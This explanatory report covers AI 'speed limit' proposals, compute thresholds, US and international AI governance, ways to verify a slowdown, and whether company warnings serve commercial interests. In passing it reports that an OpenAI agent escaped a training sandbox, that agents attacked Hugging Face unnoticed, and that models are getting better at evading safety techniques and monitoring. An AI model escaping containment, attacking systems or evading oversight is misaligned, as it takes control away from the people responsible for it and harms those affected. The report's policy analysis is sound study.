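| What it restricts | Using new models to build their successors; passing capability levels without better safety | How capable AI becomes relative to people |
| First figure | A wait of 60 to 90 days | None |
| Who enforces it | The government | Not specified |
| How to measure progress | Several measures together | Perplexity, alongside other measures |
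| What the company has done | A 14-day wait and a six-week delay in pretraining | A pause in September; publication of its perplexity figures |

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment used in training. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

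The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the memo a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is close to right for the present proposal. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That is reasonable, but the limit cannot stop anyone until the decision is made. Amodei's plan also leaves its capability thresholds open, although a regulator would need little more than a definition of a new model and the relevant dates to enforce his waiting period.

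### What perplexity measures, and what it misses

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next piece of text from what came before. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that loss, so either can be calculated from the other, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

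OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this measure eight days before the memo. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued that prediction is the source of most of a modern model's intelligence and that other training methods mainly harness it. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Tenobrus, who works at METR, pointed out that perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure for pacing (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

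On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that loss is an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code, solve science problems and work as an assistant.

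The Japanese site oaoage set out some of Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is an index of general capability, on which higher scores are better:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

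Kaplan also objected that a company could change its loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Companies currently calculate loss with their own software, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves. A common test on hidden text could fix this, but it would not detect reinforcement learning.

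Perplexity also compares models with each other. It does not measure how far a model is ahead of people, which OpenAI's first principle is supposed to limit.

These objections rule out a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI's Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan wanted to track general capability, AI's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already published figures on the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). The two companies therefore disagree less about the method than their posts might suggest. Kaplan said Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others.

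More measures will not necessarily produce a clear answer. METR reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). These abilities matter most for recursive self-improvement. If measures disagree, a company that wants to continue will prefer the one that shows the least progress, so a rule would have to specify in advance which measure counts.

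Another option is to limit the inputs to research instead of measuring its results. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, leaving the rest for safety work and for serving customers. A company could try to avoid the limit by labeling capabilities work as safety work. For instance, an experiment on making a model follow instructions more reliably could be safety research or product improvement. Westover and Sheffield would therefore count doubtful cases as capabilities work, accepting that the limit would sometimes restrict harmless projects.

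### Why a fixed compute threshold wears out

Laws on frontier AI have mostly used the number of training operations to decide which models to cover. California's SB 53 and the laws modeled on it set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figures already include reinforcement learning, so counting later stages of training would not put those models over the threshold. A reply to that post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded it.

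The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of them: a threefold yearly gain, Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold, and a halving of the necessary computation every eight months. The table shows how each affects a model that needs 10^26 operations at the start:

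| Rate of improvement | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Fourfold a year | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Halving every eight months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |

Even at the slowest rate, in little more than two years developers could use less than a tenth of the computation to build a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations now. At the sixfold rate, measured from when Newsom signed SB 53, such a model would need about 1.8 × 10^24 operations by January 2028, when Illinois's audits begin. The law would still cover companies that kept training larger models, but it would miss a dangerous model built efficiently.

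These calculations are limited because they assume that a developer knows the best current methods, which leading companies partly keep secret, and that gains on benchmarks carry over to dangerous abilities. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Large companies will probably keep using as much of it as they can, so the threshold may work better for identifying powerful companies than powerful models.

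Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25. This would bring many of the missing models under the law, but at the sixfold rate, the tenfold reduction offsets only 15 months of progress. Amodei has said that Congress can take several years to pass a law, so the new threshold could be out of date before it took effect.

A threshold that an agency can change would last longer. The European Commission already has this power, and SB 1047 would have given it to a California agency, but SB 53 only requires officials to recommend changes. Hassabis's benchmark scores would avoid the problem but would again require measuring capability, which is difficult.

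### Who would pay for a lower threshold

In October, David Sacks attacked a bill Anthropic had drafted, which used the 10^25 threshold. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

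This objection rests on the same economic argument as the objection to differing state laws. Much of the cost of audits and legal advice does not depend on a company's size, so a large company could extend its lead by supporting the rule.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied in December that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). This shows Anthropic would accept more paperwork, but it does not answer Sacks's argument, because a rule can cover more of a rich company's models and still hurt a poorer company more.

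A better answer is the financial test in Anthropic's June proposal, which exempts developers below set levels of AI revenue and research spending. Most startups would fall below those levels, and a bill could reduce the burden on companies just above them by making duties grow with company size.

Sacks is probably right that the compute threshold will cover more companies over time, because cheaper computing will let more of them afford 10^25 operations. But their models will also be stronger. At the sixfold rate, 10^25 operations in two years would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10^26 today, which is more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. If such a model could help someone make a virus, it would be just as dangerous after the leading companies had moved further ahead, but a law limited to the current leaders would not cover it.

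### Where Congress stands

Congress had not passed a limit on AI progress by early December 2026. The reported provisions of the FRONTIER Act and the Senate Commerce Committee's draft did not include a waiting period or a ceiling on capability. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Anthropic's own draft did not contain these limits either. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said in October that the company had given the text to a few congressional offices. He said Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working on "if or how" to turn them into legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, worried that legislators would treat such a weak draft as the starting point for negotiations. Amodei's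 November outline goes much further, but it is an essay, and legislators cannot vote on it until someone defines what counts as a new model, a significant improvement and research on capabilities.

A commission could do some of that work. In June 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo proposed one with 20 members, half chosen by each party, to recommend how the government should regulate AI. Congress did not create it. A commission can bring in technical experts and give both parties a shared set of recommendations, but it cannot make companies do anything, and legislators can use it as an excuse to wait.

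A joint committee of the House and Senate would have more influence. The precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 with nine members from each chamber. It could send bills to both chambers, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it fully informed, including about secret work. A similar committee for AI could question companies in private about unreleased models and propose new thresholds when the old ones became outdated. But critics came to see the atomic committee as a promoter of the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

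Neither body could substitute for an agency with the power to change a threshold or extend a waiting period. If a commission took a year to report and Congress took another year to act, efficiency gains at the sixfold annual rate would cut the computation needed for a given capability to one thirty-sixth of its original level.

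## Requests for an international agreement

A speed limit passed by Congress would not bind a developer in China. The last part of Amodei's September plan was therefore coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. By early December 2026, governments had endorsed several declarations on AI, but none of them limited how capable AI may become or let one country inspect another's developers.

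### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Amodei presented Anthropic's safety policy there and called such policies a prototype for regulation. Musk wanted an independent referee who could watch the leading companies and warn of danger.

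In Seoul in May 2024, governments put innovation and inclusion beside safety on the agenda. The companies mainly brought promises to publish safety frameworks.

At the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. In *Le Monde*, Altman had urged Europeans to let innovators innovate. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for security risks to be treated with more urgency at the next one.

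The next summit, India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, dealt mostly with economic benefits and wider access. The United States and China both endorsed its voluntary declaration. Altman said there that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, as he had proposed in 2023. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

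### What the companies asked of the Security Council

On September 23, 2026, Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei said that in one or two years, maybe less, AI could amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (*Tech leaders to UN*, ABC News, 2026).

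Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models, and common standards for testing. Altman asked for shared ways to measure capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments about new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reported that he also said OpenAI had slowed its development alone before and would do so again. Bengio went further and called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*), as Altman had done before the Senate in 2023.

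The ban on AI-made biological weapons would be easy to sign because most countries have already agreed to a similar one. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop such weapons by any means. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program after joining. A new agreement would add protection mainly if it gave developers duties, such as testing models for biological abilities and keeping safeguards on dangerous models. Those duties would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download and alter.

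The governments' replies differed widely. Kratsios said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right that the world could not leave the problem to them. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reported that France's foreign minister wanted capabilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, which is close to Amodei's idea of pacing. Russia's representative said each state should decide on its own controls. The United States, Russia and China can each veto a binding Council resolution. The September meeting was a briefing and created no obligations.

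### Burnham's pact and the line between Washington and Beijing

That September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that Britain could act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after Trump said he would resist such limits, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

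On November 30 Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact and said its central principle was that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

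These guardrails resemble the company plans more than a speed limit. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, two days before the announcement. The announcement does not report that either man endorsed the pact. The first guardrail, a promise to keep AI under control, may be the hardest, because a government could sign it without anyone knowing how to fulfil it. In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

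The United States and China say they have agreed to a smaller step, establishing a channel for AI incidents. They announced this after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, along with an AI dialogue whose next exchange is due by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the subject. Economic officials had earlier discussed early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But the summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*.

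Such a line could matter in an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, the Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether China was under attack. The American government could call to explain that the agents had escaped, and perhaps help stop them. But it would need to know already what had happened, and OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was under way.

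### The call for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Bengio, Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon signed the statement, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

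Altman and Brockman came nearer to this position in their November 2026 memo. The main difference is that the statement forbids development until scientists and the public are satisfied, while OpenAI's proposal allows it to continue up to each threshold and lets a developer with sufficient safeguards pass. Amodei assumes that companies will build each next model, and his waiting period regulates how soon they may use it. The ban also gives the public a veto that neither company offers, though the statement includes no method for measuring public support.

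| | Status in early December 2026 | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed in 2023 by 28 countries and the EU | Recognizes catastrophic risk; sets no enforceable duties |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced by both governments in September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits; a line for incidents |
| US–China military memorandum | Both sides agreed in September to sign it | Crisis communication between the armed forces |
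| Manchester Compact | Proposed for the 2027 G20 | Four guardrails, with standards to follow |
| Ban on AI-made biological weapons | Proposed by Amodei | A first, narrow agreement |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Public statement | No development until both conditions hold |

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes the military memorandum, which is about preventing crises in general.

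### Cooperation and chip controls

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay proposing global coordination also urged the US government to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machinery out of China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese use of data centers abroad. In November, Amodei described the third step of his plan as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he applauded the incident line in a footnote.

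He had told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that fear of a race and support for chip controls "aren't really opposed". He worried about a race between two equally matched countries, because neither could slow down without falling behind. A country with a two-year lead can spend one year on safety and still be ahead, and chips are how it keeps that lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap.

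Chinese executives have said that the controls hurt their companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that China's best chips were falling further behind American ones.

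In the Chinese state-run Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang said Amodei could not ask for China's cooperation while openly trying to hold it back. Amodei wrote that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period he considers geopolitically most important. In the United States, Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI cold war. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip controls partly to the belief that whoever first builds AI with general human abilities wins everything, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

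The Cold War offers some support to both sides. Western countries restricted sales of computers to the Soviet Union for decades while the superpowers negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, so a country can deny technology to a rival and still reach agreements with it. But the first of those limits, in 1972, came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. Amodei's argument explains why the country in the lead could risk slowing down. It gives the country behind much less reason to do so, because an agreement to slow equally would preserve the gap. China might accept in return for chips, but Amodei wants to keep the restrictions on selling them.

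### What China's government and developers say

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit. It calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, which is Burnham's central principle. It also opposes exclusive groups of countries and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, and that September Chinese officials published a revised safety framework that lists loss of control among the risks.

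China's ambassador, Fu Cong, kept to the same position at the Security Council. He wanted every country to be free to choose its AI technology, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique", and called on countries to promote open-source models. That last request conflicts with any agreement that depends on keeping dangerous models from spreading. China's commerce ministry has also rejected American accusations of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Its statement came days before Amodei's essay, so it was not a reply to him, although some reports described it as one.

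Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to red-team their models, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models' abilities and limits. The promises are similar to those the White House obtained in 2023, and neither set includes a duty to stop.

### How one country could check another's slowdown

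A limit on computing power is the easiest kind to verify, because large training runs need many chips. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips working for 90 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, together they draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small city.

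The first task is to count the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, so governments could now begin registering each chip at the factory and tracking its sales. The count would miss chips already smuggled and chips China makes for itself, and export controls give China a strong reason to make more.

Inspectors would then visit data centers, because satellites can find large sites but cannot show what the computers are doing. Visits need permission but no new technology. If a country registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who looked for 300 registered chips chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This check would not detect secret chips that had never been registered.

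Monitoring the training itself is much harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. Countries would first need chips that their owners cannot tamper with, and a way to check the record without learning trade secrets. Governments also distrust each other, and one may suspect that a monitoring device the other finds reassuring is meant for spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied having built them.

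Reinforcement learning makes verification harder, because much of its computation consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like serving customers. Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to verify between countries, since inspectors would have to know which model a company's researchers were using each day. Even METR, working inside Anthropic by invitation, could not publish most of its best evidence, and neither government is likely to give its rival's inspectors as much access as METR had.

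Efficiency gains would weaken any of these checks over time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the training run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 900 in two years, few enough to hide in an ordinary office building with a good power supply.

### What a cheater could gain

If both countries agree to advance at half speed and one secretly continues at full speed, it gains six months on the other after a year. If inspectors catch it after three months, it gains only six weeks. The gain is the time before detection multiplied by the share of speed the honest country gave up. It could be much larger if the cheater's new models sped up its research, because each month of secret work would then produce more than the last.

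A country that is 12 months ahead in AI development could lose six months to a cheater and still lead, so it can tolerate imperfect inspection. If the leader gained six months by cheating, the other country would be 18 months behind. China therefore needs reliable inspection more than the United States does, as long as it is behind. But an honest list of China's chips would also show American officials how many restricted chips smugglers had delivered. While the export controls remain, China would have to give the United States evidence useful for enforcing them before it could prove that it had slowed its AI development.

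## Whether the warnings serve the companies that make them

According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb its fixed costs and startups cannot. Chinese state media had also accused Amodei of commercial motives. Both accusations draw on an old theory about why companies ask for regulation, and that theory explains some of what AI companies have done.

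### Why an industry may want rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought established companies usually prefer protection from new competitors to money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. If five companies split $100 million a year, each gets $20 million, but if the money draws in 15 more, each gets only $5 million. A licensing requirement that keeps those 15 out prevents this.

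Stigler tested the theory on American truck regulations. By the early 1930s every state limited trucks' size and weight, and railroads were losing short-distance freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the 48 states, limits on four-wheeled trucks were looser where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, since trucks threatened them less there. But limits were also looser where farms had more trucks and where the roads were better. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation between states. Since road quality was one of them, concern about road damage may have shaped the rules alongside the railroads' interests.

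Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate it with the idea. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. But Stigler recognized that an industry cannot fully control the regulation it gets, because small companies gain more influence than their market share would give them, procedures cause delay, and powerful outsiders get a say. An AI company that asks for a regulator takes the same risks.

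In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. Politicians can satisfy both groups while publicly citing only the moral reason.

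But the two groups would disagree about some details. Baptists, unlike bootleggers, would welcome more police to catch illegal sellers. Which burdensome provisions an AI company accepts is therefore more informative than whether it says it wants regulation.

The analogy is imperfect because one AI company can play both parts. Anthropic has employees who fear that AI could kill everyone and investors who expect a return.

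### What researchers have found in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They counted industry influence as capture only if it led to a policy that harmed the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good law would not count.

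| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as steering officials toward particular risks | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Status, as experts or as admired executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

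Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI rules to affect competition, which Stigler had stressed, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars, since few newcomers could afford one. The other said companies were not yet trying to protect their markets because their products had not succeeded commercially. That reason no longer holds, since Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) described Anthropic in June 2026 as a $965 billion company and one of the fastest-growing startups ever.

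A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then spend little more, while their competitors would have to catch up. This fits the state transparency laws fairly well, since the leading developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them.

Wei and colleagues, citing news reports, also wrote that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. Researchers do not appear to have tested this by systematically comparing companies' public statements with their lobbying. Two newer studies examine the public record instead.

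In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news stories about the EU's AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common mechanisms was "narrative capture", meaning influence over how people understand the subject. News stories are good evidence of what companies tried, but much weaker evidence that a law turned out worse as a result.

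*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments would be expected to contain more of it than others did. Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone do little to help companies capture regulators through superior information. The study did not cover private meetings, where companies can say things they would not want competitors or journalists to read.

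### What companies could gain or lose

Two weeks after Amodei's September essay, the Associated Press asked what AI companies had to gain from their warnings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favor and control over their own safety rules (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The midterm elections were weeks away, and Anthropic and OpenAI both needed capital before selling shares to the public.

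Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from dangers that already exist, such as military AI that helps to kill people. Critics made the same objection in 2023. It applies less well to Anthropic, because the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models at the time, and because Amodei's essay relied heavily on a hacking incident that had already happened.

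An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed to her company's recent pause in training its most advanced models, and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Anthropic's reply is accurate, although the company asked the White House for less in 2025 than it had asked Congress for in 2023. OpenAI's pause was a real sacrifice, but it followed an agent's escape and did not commit the company to supporting any particular law.

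The table lists the main ways a company could benefit, with a fact that counts against each.

| Possible gain | How it would work | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers to rivals | Audits and legal advice take a larger share of a startup's revenue | Anthropic's proposal and the state laws exempt most small developers from the main duties |
| Control over standards | The law requires what the company already does | Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is far longer than Anthropic's own 14 |
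| Publicity | A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful | Warnings can frighten customers and attract regulators |
| Legal cover | The company can tell a court that it gave a warning or followed the rules | Amodei does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits |
| Public favor before a share sale | Investors may trust a company that seems careful | OpenAI postponed its share sale, citing safety |

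The timing of some warnings encouraged suspicion. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic wrote that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown. Bloomberg noted that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Because the slowdown depended on peers agreeing, the post required no immediate sacrifice from Anthropic.

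The companies were harmed in other ways. Anthropic gave up sales while it held back Mythos Preview, and lost more when the Commerce Department's order led it to shut off two models in June. The Federal Trade Commission later investigated both Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China, and Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A company that wanted only good relations with the government would probably not have warned about these risks.

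Anthropic's costliest political fight was about how customers may use its models. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them, after Anthropic refused to permit all lawful uses, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. The episode is evidence that the company is willing to lose business over a principle, though the principle was not about slowing AI down.

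### Karpf's case against trusting a sincere executive

Karpf wrote of Amodei, "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying", but argued that the belief gives way when it conflicts with commercial ambition. His main evidence was that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also thought that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way.

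Anthropic's earlier promise to pause is the best support for that prediction, since the company dropped it as it stood to lose more by keeping it. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November is harder to explain as an advantage for Anthropic. It would most delay companies whose new models greatly speed up research, and Anthropic may well be one of them. But slowing every company could still help a leading one by making it harder for others to overtake it.

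Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn will eventually apply to work there, and that if they earn as much, someone with a stake in Anthropic is probably paying them. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Paying evaluators from a common fund and barring them from joining the evaluated company for a few years would each help, but neither would work if the company could still end the evaluation whenever it liked.

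He would rather the government enforce existing law. He cited Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Relying on existing law would avoid letting the companies design their own regulator, but holding them liable after a catastrophe would not undo it.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus for potential shareholders, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, Nolan reported.

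These warnings differ from those in an essay because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The State of AI, a news site, argued that Anthropic had risked unusually little by discussing existential risk until it had to do so under legal liability. That liability makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the danger to impress people. But shareholders are much more likely to sue a company for leaving out a risk than for including one that never happens, so lawyers advise companies to list nearly every risk.

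The length of a company's warnings is weak evidence of how worried it is. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares how many words companies wrote about risks. Anthropic wrote 69,800 and Meta wrote 15,600. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose products are not expected to end civilization, wrote 50,400.

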